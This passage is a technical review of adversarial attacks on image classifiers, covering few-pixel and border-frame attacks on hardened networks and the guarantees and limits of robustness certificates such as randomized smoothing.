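| Sehwag, l2 | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

(GRS gave the figures for the ordinary network and for 20 pixels. The simpler version, which is about as strong on CIFAR-10, gave the rest. Nobody needed to test the ordinary network beyond ten pixels, because a larger budget includes every ten-pixel change.)

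Norm training roughly quadruples the number of pixels an attacker needs for the same effect, from five on the ordinary network to about 20 on the hardened ones. With five pixels changed, 45% or 60% of images survive the attack on the hardened networks, compared with 6% on the ordinary one. These results support the suggestion in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training helps against sparse changes.

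The likely reason is that norm training weakens each pixel's influence as well as the pixels' combined influence. During the search, the researchers restored one randomly chosen changed pixel in images the network still classified correctly, and measured how much of the correct class's lead came back. The average was 2.38 points on the ordinary network, 0.27 on Gowal's and 0.36 on Sehwag's. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because networks score on different scales and hardened ones often have smaller leads to lose. That may be why a roughly ninefold drop in a pixel's influence on Gowal's network only quadruples the number of pixels an attacker needs.

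The architecture itself can do better than this. Another PreAct ResNet-18, trained on few-pixel attacks, kept 34.8% with 20 pixels changed.

### Larger photographs and the XCiT

ImageNet pictures in these tests have 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176, so a limit of 50 pixels covers 0.1% of the picture. The 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 cover about 2%. The researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on four networks hardened against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The second and third columns below again come from Croce and colleagues, who use 5,000 images for ImageNet. The other columns come from GRS.

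| Network | No attack | Attack within 4/255 | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 26.2% | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Debenedetti XCiT-S12 | 72.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

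Hardening helped the ResNet-50s surprisingly little. With 20 pixels changed, the two hardened versions scored 20.3% and 16.9%, and the ordinary one scored 17.2%. The hardened versions start from a lower accuracy, so the attack broke a smaller share of the images they had classified correctly, about 69% compared with 78% for the ordinary network. That is a real benefit, but it hardly changes how many answers are right under attack. The tighter limit of 4/255 in training may partly explain this small effect.

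Of the hardened networks, only the XCiT held up much better, keeping 26.4% with 50 pixels changed, more than three times as much as any other. With 20 pixels changed, it did slightly better than under the l-infinity attack it was trained to resist. Repeating the 50-pixel search from different random starts barely changed the result, so luck in the search can't explain the lead.

We can't tell from these results whether the transformer design explains XCiT's resistance, although working with patches might dilute the effect of a single pixel. The researchers didn't test an ordinary XCiT, so we don't know how much of the resistance was there before hardening. The hardened XCiT's developers also trained it with their own recipe, which used lighter data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) than is usual for transformers. And it was already the most accurate of the four hardened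 networks and the most robust within 4/255. On ImageNet, the networks rank in the same order on both of those measures as they do when 50 pixels are changed, so it is hard to separate the effect of the architecture from the general quality of the network.

The CIFAR-10 results only weakly support the transformer explanation. The XCiT again has the best few-pixel score of the five l-infinity networks, but it leads the others by only three to six points and still scores only 8.5%. XCiT is also an unusual transformer, since it relates features to one another instead of relating patches directly, and it contains small convolutions. Its results might not carry over to more common designs.

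Some of the apparent resistance may be due to weaknesses in the attacks. Their results differed more on the XCiT than on any other hardened ImageNet network. With 100 pixels changed, Sparse-RS left 34.0% of images unbroken, GRS left 14.5%, and only 11.7% survived both GRS and the full ensemble. When each attack breaks many images that another misses, a better attack could probably break more.

### Early tests of l-infinity training

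Soon after Mądry and colleagues published their hardened networks, researchers noticed that l-infinity training protects against only a narrow range of attacks. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, used an elastic-net attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small l1 norm while also keeping its l2 norm down. They built the adversarial images on other networks and tested them on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. According to Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, this fooled the network more often than the attacks Mądry and colleagues had considered. Their paper also cites an experiment in which randomly flipping five pixels made the hardened MNIST network perform worse than an equivalent undefended one. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a stray white pixel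 is unlike most of the background.

Galloway and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simple, easily inspected linear classifier that tells the digit 3 from the digit 7. Ordinary training gave 98.4% accuracy on clean images but only 1% under an l-infinity attack with a limit of 0.25. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to about 71%, with about 96% on clean images, but left the classifier relying on a few large weights, much as the theory of linear classifiers predicts. Turning about 20 pixels white where the weights were most extreme reduced its accuracy to chance.

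The ordinary classifier withstood the same kind of change. But this comparison may overstate its robustness, because the researchers chose which pixels to change by looking at the weights of classifiers that relied on only a few pixels. Choosing pixels based on the ordinary classifier's own weights might have done more damage.

On colour photographs, they tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by randomly swapping colour values within each picture. With 26% of the values swapped, the network classified 31.7% of images correctly. A small four-layer network trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, classified 63.1% correctly. This smaller network had 0.4% as many parameters and was less accurate on clean images.

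The evidence against adversarial training is more mixed than Galloway and colleagues suggest. The same network without hardening scored only 15.4%, so hardening had doubled its accuracy. The hardened network also beat the small one until about 11% of the values had changed (roughly 340 of 3,072), far more than a few-pixel attack would change. The description of the small network's training suggests that it had also learned from l-infinity adversarial examples. If so, the experiment compares two hardened networks, and the difference lies in their size and weight decay.

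Random swapping is a weak attack, so they also ran JSMA, the greedy attack that picks inputs by their slope. With ten images and up to 1% of the colour values changed, JSMA produced its chosen wrong class in 33% of attempts on the hardened network and 20% on the small one. With 100 images, the rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, so most of the small network's advantage disappeared.

### What can a single pixel do?

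The best-known attack changes one pixel, but the 2026 tests of hardened networks start at five. Kotyan and Vargas tested one-pixel changes in an older assessment that ran both few-pixel and l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. The few-pixel attacks could change 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels, and the l-infinity attacks could change every value by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps out of 255. Their attacks used only the class probabilities. For most tests they replaced differential evolution with CMA-ES, another evolutionary search, which adapts the spread of its guesses.

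Changing one pixel fooled all seven undefended networks on some images, ranging from 9% of images for DenseNet to 58% for LeNet. With ten pixels, the attack succeeded on 77% to 99% of images for each network except CapsNet. On CapsNet, the search failed for 12 of 100 images even with 127 pixels.

The assessment also covered three defences, each added to the same type of ResNet. Adversarial training trains the network against l-infinity attacks, total variance minimisation smooths the picture before classifying it, and feature squeezing removes fine colour detail. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better for the network.

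| ResNet | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Adversarial training | 22% | 52% | 66% | 86% | 3% | 12% | 25% | 57% |
| Total variance minimisation | 16% | 12% | 20% | 24% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| Feature squeezing | 17% | 49% | 69% | 78% | 26% | 63% | 66% | 74% |

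Adversarial training reduced the success rate of l-infinity attacks at every perturbation level, including from 76% to 25% at 5/255, but made almost no difference against few-pixel attacks. Smoothing looks much better in both halves of the table, but the smoothed network classified only 47.55% of unaltered images correctly, too few for a usable classifier.

The first column probably doesn't mean that adversarial training made one-pixel attacks easier. Each figure is based on only 100 images. On the undefended ResNet, the one-pixel attack succeeded 12% of the time with CMA-ES, 24% with differential evolution, and 29% in a later test on other images. The 22% for the hardened network falls within that range. The smoothing row shows another sign of noise, because the three-pixel attack succeeded less often than the one-pixel attack, although an attacker who may change three pixels can always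 do at least as well as one who may change only one.

The weak search also explains why this assessment found no benefit from norm training at ten pixels, while the 2026 tests found a clear one. The assessment's attack succeeded on 85% of images against the undefended ResNet, whereas GRS reduced a similar ordinary network to 0.1% robust accuracy. The older search had therefore missed many vulnerable images, which made the undefended network look about as robust as the hardened one. Hardened networks have also improved since then.

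In the one direct test on a hardened network, an older model, one-pixel attacks succeeded on 22 of 100 images. Chance alone could put the true rate between about 15% and 31%, and a stronger search might raise it. The five-pixel results give a rough ceiling for newer networks, because every one-pixel change is also a permitted five-pixel change. Five-pixel attacks succeeded on about 48% of the images that Gowal's network normally classifies correctly, and on about 34% for Sehwag's l2 network. One-pixel attacks must succeed less often than that, unless the five-pixel search missed many vulnerable images.

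## Can an attacker confined to the border of an image fool a classifier?

An attacker who can change only the border of an image can make an ordinary network misclassify nearly every picture, even without touching the object in it, as few-pixel attacks can. The attacker can put a thin, brightly coloured frame around the picture, or slightly shift the colours of the outermost pixels and widen the altered band until the predicted label changes. A person can still name the picture, because its subject is usually near the middle. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, kept their patches on the outer border of images to make sure the true label stayed the same.

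### One frame for every picture

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, considered an attacker who uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past a site's filter without spoiling them for viewers. Their attack adds a frame around the image and leaves every original pixel unchanged. The same frame works on almost any picture, so the attacker computes it once and then pastes it onto each new one.

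The attack is white-box. Learning the frame resembles training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only the frame changes:

1. Fill the frame with random numbers. A sigmoid function turns each of them into a value between 0 and 1, so the colours are always valid.
2. Take a batch of 32 training images and put the current frame around each one.
3. Run the network on the framed images and average the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class.
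4. Follow the gradient to change the frame so that this average falls.
5. Repeat with the next batch, for five passes through the ImageNet training images.

For $N$ images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, the frame $\theta$ therefore approximately solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}\bigl(x_i \text{ surrounded by } \theta\bigr).$$

Żołna and colleagues then measured accuracy on validation images that had not been used to learn the frame. The ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, correctly classified 76.13% of unframed images. The video network correctly classified 85.95% of unframed clips from UCF101, a collection of videos of people performing 101 actions.

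| Frame | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, black | 72.99% | 72.90% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| ImageNet, random colours | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| ImageNet, learned | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| UCF101, random colours | 82.57% | 80.53% | 81.11% | 79.74% |
| UCF101, learned | 65.77% | 22.12% | 9.45% | 2.05% |

On ImageNet, a black frame lowers accuracy by three or four percentage points, and a random frame lowers it by six to nine. Most of the damage therefore comes from the learned pattern rather than the presence of a frame.

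The learned frame comes close to making ResNet-50 give every picture the same label, which would yield 0.1% accuracy with 1,000 classes. The network labels most framed pictures "maypole", and that is usually the most common label again when the researchers learn a new frame from scratch. They suspect that maypoles are so colourful that a frame can easily resemble one. But the attack doesn't depend on maypoles. When the researchers learned four-pixel frames for eight chosen classes, the network gave the chosen label to between 99.15% and 99.98% of the pictures.

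For video, the attacker puts the same frame around every image in the clip, so it doesn't flicker. The clips measure 112 by 112 pixels, and a one-pixel frame makes up about 3.5% of each enlarged image. A two-pixel frame makes up the same share of an enlarged ImageNet picture. Accuracy is 65.77% on the clips with the one-pixel frame, but 0.44% on ImageNet with the two-pixel frame. The frame's share of the picture is clearly not the only thing that affects accuracy, although the two networks and tasks differ in many other ways.

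### When the network expects a fixed size

ResNet-50 can process a picture that has grown by a few pixels. If a classifier insists on 224 by 224, the attacker has to fit the frame into that size. Żołna and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

| Method | 1 pixel wide | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the frame and let the picture grow | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
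| Shrink the picture, then add the frame | 33.87% | 1.09% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Cover the outermost pixels with the frame | 43.78% | 3.20% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Add the frame, then shrink everything | 56.12% | 20.00% | 5.32% | 1.19% |

Shrinking the framed image blends the frame with the pixels next to it, which weakens thin frames most. The last two rows probably understate what an attacker could do, because the researchers reused frames learned for the other two layouts. Even so, a four-pixel frame reduces accuracy to almost zero in all four cases.

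A frame that enlarges the picture has no perturbation norm. The original has 150,528 colour values and the version with a one-pixel frame has 153,228, so the two can't be subtracted value by value. L-infinity bounds and pixel budgets therefore don't apply to such an attack. One could compare the framed picture with the same picture inside a black frame, but using a grey frame instead would give a different number, and there is no reason to prefer either.

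A one-pixel-wide frame around the edge of an image can change up to 892 pixels, each to any colour. This puts it far outside an l-infinity ball of 4/255 and far above the limits of 20 to 150 pixels in the few-pixel tests on ImageNet.

### Frames made for a single picture

An attacker can also compute a new frame for each picture. In the Sparse-RS paper, Croce and colleagues adapted their random search to frames covering the outermost pixels. The frame's position is fixed, so the search varies only the colours. At each step it picks a square that overlaps the frame and tries one random extreme colour on the overlapping part. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and towards the end it changes only one colour value at a time.

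With a two-pixel frame and up to 10,000 queries, the black-box search succeeded on 90.2% of pictures for a VGG network and 94.0% for a ResNet, both undefended ImageNet classifiers, with median query counts of 763 and 588. A white-box version, which used gradients, succeeded on every picture. With a three-pixel frame, a randomly chosen target class and up to 50,000 queries, the black-box search succeeded on 65.7% of pictures for the VGG network and 88.0% for the ResNet, and the white-box version again succeeded on all of them.

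A two-pixel frame contains 1,776 pixels (the paper prints 1,176, apparently by mistake). Under the same query limit, Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.6% and 94.6% of pictures by changing 50 pixels anywhere in the image. Being able to choose the locations therefore helped more than having 35 times as many pixels. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of searching through so many colours without gradients, since the white-box attack on the frame never failed.

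Frames depend heavily on the network they were made for. Croce and colleagues learned universal frames for chosen target classes on one network and tested them on both. On new pictures, the frames succeeded at least 99.3% of the time against the first network and 0.0% of the time against the other. Żołna and colleagues had argued that white-box access is a realistic assumption because an attacker can use a substitute network. These results undercut that argument for targeted frames, though causing any wrong answer on another network is easier than causing a particular one.

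### A faint border that widens

A bright frame is easy to see. Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, wanted a change that people would overlook, and chose the border partly because viewers tend to look at the centre of a picture. Their attack uses the gradient of the whole image but sets it to zero everywhere except in the border:

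1. Start with a border one pixel wide and a step size of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Move every colour value in the border by one step in the direction that raises the loss. Do this up to 15 times, stopping if the label changes.
3. Accept the result if the label has changed and the picture is close enough to the original, or if the step size has reached its minimum of 3.
4. Otherwise go back to the original picture, widen the border by one pixel, multiply the step size by 0.75 (but never go below the minimum), and try again.

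These step sizes apply to the six convolutional networks in the experiments. Alrasheedi and Zhong used slightly different steps to attack two vision transformers. Most of the networks classified pictures from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as golf balls, churches and parachutes. The attack used only pictures that the network had classified correctly.

| Border width | Share of the picture | Average success rate |
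|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 8% | 55.8% |
| 10 pixels | 17% | 81.6% |
| 20 pixels | 32% | 95.2% |
| 30 pixels | 46% | 97.5% |
| 40 pixels | 58% | 98.7% |

The abstract gives the result for a border 20 pixels wide and describes it as "using only 32% of the input image content". On a 224 by 224 picture, that border contains 16,320 pixels, and even the five-pixel border contains 4,380. Both attacks change far more pixels than a few-pixel attack, so they provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with 20 or 50 pixels.

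The attack is also not an ordinary l-infinity attack. Each step is small, but the steps add up, and the algorithm never projects the result back into a fixed norm ball. In a one-pixel border, fifteen steps of 10 could change a colour value by 150. For borders at least six pixels wide, the step size is 3, so a value could change by 45, more than five times the usual limit of 8. The actual changes may be smaller because the attack often stops early.

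The test for closeness is also lenient. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score that rises as the average squared change over the whole picture falls. The threshold of 40 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 steps out of 255. Because the average includes the untouched middle, a one-pixel border, which is under 2% of the picture, can have a root-mean-square change of about 19 steps and still meet the threshold. Alrasheedi and Zhong relied on scores of this kind instead of asking people whether they could see the change.

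Large changes were much more effective than faint ones. A comparison attack replaced the outer five pixels with random colours and then adjusted those colours by gradient steps. These frames succeeded on about 96% of pictures, averaged over the eight networks, while a faint border of the same width succeeded on 55.8%. The frame attack could take 50 steps and the faint-border attack only 15, which accounts for some of the difference.

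Their conclusion that vision transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks is doubtful. The more vulnerable transformer had to distinguish 200 classes in enlarged 64 by 64 pixel images, and it was right only 74% of the time before any attack. The other transformer classified the same ten classes as the convolutional networks. It was harder to fool than a ResNet-50 when the border was narrow, and the two became comparable only when the border was 25 pixels wide.

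### Frames on hardened networks

These experiments all used undefended networks. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 to resist l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, l2 changes of up to 0.5 or l1 changes of up to 12. They then attacked 1,000 test images with a one-pixel-wide frame, 18 pixels anywhere in the image, or a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The table gives the networks' accuracy under these attacks.

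| Training | No attack | 18 free pixels | 5 by 5 patch | One-pixel frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| l-infinity | 81.9% | 7.3% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| l2 | 87.8% | 13.2% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| l1 | 83.5% | 40.9% | 41.3% | 21.1% |

Training against norm-bounded perturbations helps against frames, but the best of these networks still misclassifies about three quarters of the framed pictures. The figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. Each column comes from a different attack, so comparisons down a column are more reliable than across a row.

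The l-infinity network is the weakest of the three hardened networks against 18 free pixels but the strongest against a frame. A likely reason is that a one-pixel frame on an image this small contains 124 pixels, about 12% of the total. For a linear classifier, changing 18 pixels can do great damage only if a few weights are large, whereas a frame adds up the effects of 372 colour values. Training against l-infinity changes limits the combined effect of many values, which is the protection needed against a frame. Networks that Croce and Hein trained on several norms at once did slightly better, keeping 29% to 33%.

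A wider frame can eliminate the benefit. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, trained a video network against l-infinity changes of 4/255, and it classified 49.0% of UCF101 videos correctly under attacks within that limit. A ten-pixel frame computed for each video reduced its accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 1.6% for an undefended network. The l-infinity training raised accuracy from 8.4% to 67.1% against changes to 100 randomly placed pixels in each image, but the random placement makes that a weak attack.

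A rough calculation shows why the results on CIFAR-10 and on video could differ so much. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to every colour value. An l-infinity attacker with limit $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the total weight. A frame that covers a share $s$ of the picture shifts it by at most $s$ times the total weight, because no value can change by more than 1. The frame is therefore up to

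$$\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

times as strong. For the CIFAR-10 frame this is 0.121 divided by 0.031, or about 4. The ten-pixel video frame covers 32.5% of each image and the training limit was 4/255, so the ratio is about 21. Real networks don't weight all pixels equally, but training against an attack offers little hope against one that is 20 times stronger.

Training on frames defends much better against frames. Another of Lo and Patel's networks, trained on framed videos, kept 80.5% accuracy with a ten-pixel frame but only 7.1% under the l-infinity attack. The frame is always in the same place, so the network may have learned to ignore the outer ten pixels. Training on videos with an adversarial rectangle in a random place carried over better, with 54.0% accuracy against frames. All of these attacks took only five gradient steps, so longer attacks might lower the higher accuracies considerably.

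Lo and Patel also computed frames on an undefended network and tested them on a different network, which they had trained in five ways against several kinds of attack. The frames lowered its accuracy by 2 to 18 percentage points, depending on the training. So frames designed to cause any wrong answer can transfer to another network to some extent, unlike the targeted frames that Croce and colleagues tested.

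### Why does the border carry any weight?

These attacks can work even if the border isn't special. By the same rough calculation, covering the outermost row of pixels on an ImageNet picture is about as strong as an l-infinity attack at 4/255, and an ordinary ResNet-50 has no robustness to attacks of that strength.

Many networks also give a feature the same weight wherever it lies in the image. ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 picture to a 7 by 7 grid and averages the features over the grid before choosing a class. Of the 49 positions, 24 lie along the edge. Border features that strongly indicate a maypole can therefore outweigh those of a dog in the centre. Żołna and colleagues drew heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the network's answer. In the few examples they show, the maps highlight the object in the original picture and the border in the framed one.

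Convolution also makes the border unusual, because a 3 by 3 grid of weights centred on an outermost pixel extends past the edge of the picture. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero padding. Suppose a filter subtracts the value on the left from the value on the right. On an even grey area with value 0.5, it gives 0. At the left edge, however, the value on the left is a padding zero, so the filter gives 0.5. This response marks the edge of the picture, and later layers can spread the information inwards. A convolutional network can therefore learn where things are, even though it applies the same weights everywhere. Alrasheedi and Zhong cite earlier research on this effect as one of their reasons for attacking the border.

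The success of frames trained to produce a chosen class fits better with the simpler explanation that a frame supplies strong evidence for a wrong class than with the idea that it disrupts the network's information about position. A random frame should disrupt that information about as well as a learned one, yet it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only six to nine points. None of these studies tested the positional explanation directly.

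Padding can also make a single border pixel less influential. With zero padding, an interior pixel contributes to nine of the first layer's sums for each 3 by 3 filter, while an edge pixel contributes to six and a corner pixel to four. This agrees with Vargas and Su's observation that failed one-pixel attacks tended to lie farther from the centre.

Gavrikov and Keuper studied where attacks change a picture when they can alter any part of it. They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with zero padding and with padding that repeats the outermost pixels, mirrors the picture at its edge, or wraps around to the opposite side. They then averaged the size of the changes at each position over all successful attacks. On ordinary networks, l2 attacks mostly changed the centre. The l-infinity attacks spread their changes more evenly, except in the outermost pixels and those next to them, where two gradient-based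 attacks made larger changes than elsewhere and a random-search attack made smaller ones. The pattern depends on the attack as well as on the network.

With repeated or mirrored padding, the gradient-based l2 attack also made larger changes near the border. This may be because changing a pixel that the padding copies also changes the copy, but only the change to the original counts toward the l2 norm.

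Adversarial training removed most of these irregularities for l-infinity attacks. The perturbations became nearly uniform across the image, with only slight traces at the border, though they varied more between training runs. For l2 attacks, the irregularities remained with repeated and mirrored padding and also appeared with wrapped padding. The border still affected the decisions of adversarially trained networks. After successful l-infinity attacks, the highlighted regions in heat maps of their decisions shifted towards the edges, whereas in ordinary networks with zero padding they shifted towards the centre.

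Removing the zero padding lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 40.2% to 38.6% under a gradient-based l-infinity attack, and from 71.8% to 67.4% on unaltered images. Without padding, the network's feature maps shrink at every layer, which may explain the drops. Gavrikov and Keuper enlarged the images to compensate, but accuracy under attack then fell to 31.5%.

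## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what does it leave out?

A robustness certificate proves that no attack within a stated region around an image can change the classifier's answer. A few-pixel change usually falls outside that region. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct, or that an attacker hasn't already altered the image at the centre of the region.

### Bounding a network's outputs

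Interval bound propagation takes the range that an l-infinity limit allows for each colour value and carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes twice one input minus another, and the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, each uncertain by 0.1. The output then lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. After the last layer, the method gives a range for the winning class's lead over each rival. If every range is entirely positive, no change within the l-infinity limit can alter the classifier's answer.

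The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. If two units copy the same input and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always zero. But if the input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the interval method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the copies as independent. Failure to certify an input therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

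Networks need special training to keep the ranges narrow. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way for a perturbation limit of 2/255. The network misclassified 29.84% of unaltered images, and an attack raised the error rate to 45.09%. For 49.98% of images, the network's answer was wrong or had no certificate. Its true robust accuracy at 2/255 therefore lies between 50.0% and 54.9%.

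Another family of methods limits how fast the class scores can change. If the winning class leads by $m$, and moving the image by a distance $d$ can change that lead by at most $Kd$, where $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, then the answer cannot change within a radius of $m/K$. With a lead of 2 and $K = 4$, the certified radius is 0.5. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but it is usually much larger than necessary. For example, ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 58. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances and so have a constant of exactly 1. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and had correct, certified answers on 55.8% at an l2 radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

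### Certifying with noise

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's weights. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this method and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for l2. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself.

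Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer under every perturbation with an l2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The runner-up can have at most the remaining probability, $1 - p_A$, and with that bound the formula simplifies to

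$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud by $\delta$, so most of the new cloud still covers the old one if the shift is small compared with the noise. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, among all those that give the winning answer with probability $p_A$ on the old cloud, would give it least often on the new one. The worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability falls to

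$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This lower bound on the winning answer's probability stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $R$. In the example, a perturbation of length 1 leaves that probability at 63% or more. Turning one pixel from black to white, a perturbation of length 1.73, could reduce it to 13%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone. For any longer perturbation, some network with the same probabilities would change its answer. A real network may still resist much larger perturbations.

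Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the answer and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

The 0.1% is the maximum chance that unlucky noise samples produce a certificate with too large a radius, so no more than ten such errors would be expected in 10,000 certificates. The procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound is only 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8 times the noise level.

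A service that needs only an answer can use far fewer copies, but it must abstain when the vote is close. An attacker may be able to bring the vote near a tie without leaving the certified region. The guarantee still holds because the service never gives a different answer, but the user gets no answer.

### How many pixels does a radius cover?

A change to $k$ pixels has an l2 length of at most $\sqrt{3k}$, reached when all $3k$ colour values change by 1. A smoothed classifier with noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99 has a certified radius of 1.16, which is too small to cover a full change to one pixel (1.73). Doubling the noise to 1 at the same probability doubles the radius to 2.33, which covers one pixel but not two (2.45).

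The table shows how high the lower bound on the top-class probability must be for larger numbers of pixels. "Out of reach" means that even 100,000 unanimous copies wouldn't be enough at an error probability of 0.1%.

| Pixels fully changed | l2 length | Probability needed, noise 0.5 | Probability needed, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 99.97% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 2.45 | out of reach | 99.3% |
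| 3 | 3.00 | out of reach | 99.87% |
| 4 | 3.46 | out of reach | 99.97% |
| 5 | 3.87 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 20 | 7.75 | out of reach | out of reach |

More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified, but noise of 1 has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that removes noise from each copy before labelling it. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 86.6% with noise of 0.25, which can't cover one pixel, and 48.0% with noise of 1. Their own method uses a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image. It gave correct answers with a certified radius of at least 1.75, enough for one pixel, on 8.83% of images, and with a radius of at least 2.50, enough for two, on 3.14%.

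Results on ImageNet are better at the same radius. At a radius of 2, which covers any change to one pixel but not every change to two, the best method in Sun and colleagues' comparison certified correct answers on 25.2% of pictures. Cohen and colleagues explain that larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content disappears. The Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 1, but that radius is too small to cover every change to even one pixel.

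Published conversions of a radius into pixel changes can make the radius look larger than it is. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel or 80 steps in each of ten pixels, but this counts only one colour value per pixel. If all three colour values in one pixel change equally, the same radius allows only 147 steps in each.

The worst case depends on the picture. A mid-grey pixel is 0.87 away from black or white, so a radius of 1.16 covers every possible change to it. But a one-pixel attacker can choose any pixel, so if the picture contains even one black or white pixel, the required radius is 1.73.

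A certificate with an l-infinity radius of 8/255 doesn't cover a full change to even one pixel, and enlarging the radius can't fix this. To include every possible recolouring of any one pixel, the certified region would have to let every colour value in the image take any valid value. It would then contain every possible image, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could have such a certificate.

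The l1 norm suits a single pixel better. A full change to one pixel has an l1 length of 3. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists an earlier method, based on uniform noise, that certified 29.2% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. But covering full changes to two pixels requires a radius of 6, because the l1 length is proportional to the number of pixels changed. Certificates that count pixels directly avoid these conversions.

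### A certified answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing certifies every image at a radius of 0.67 times the noise level, although the classifier is useless. The proof is sound because the answer is the same everywhere within that radius, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

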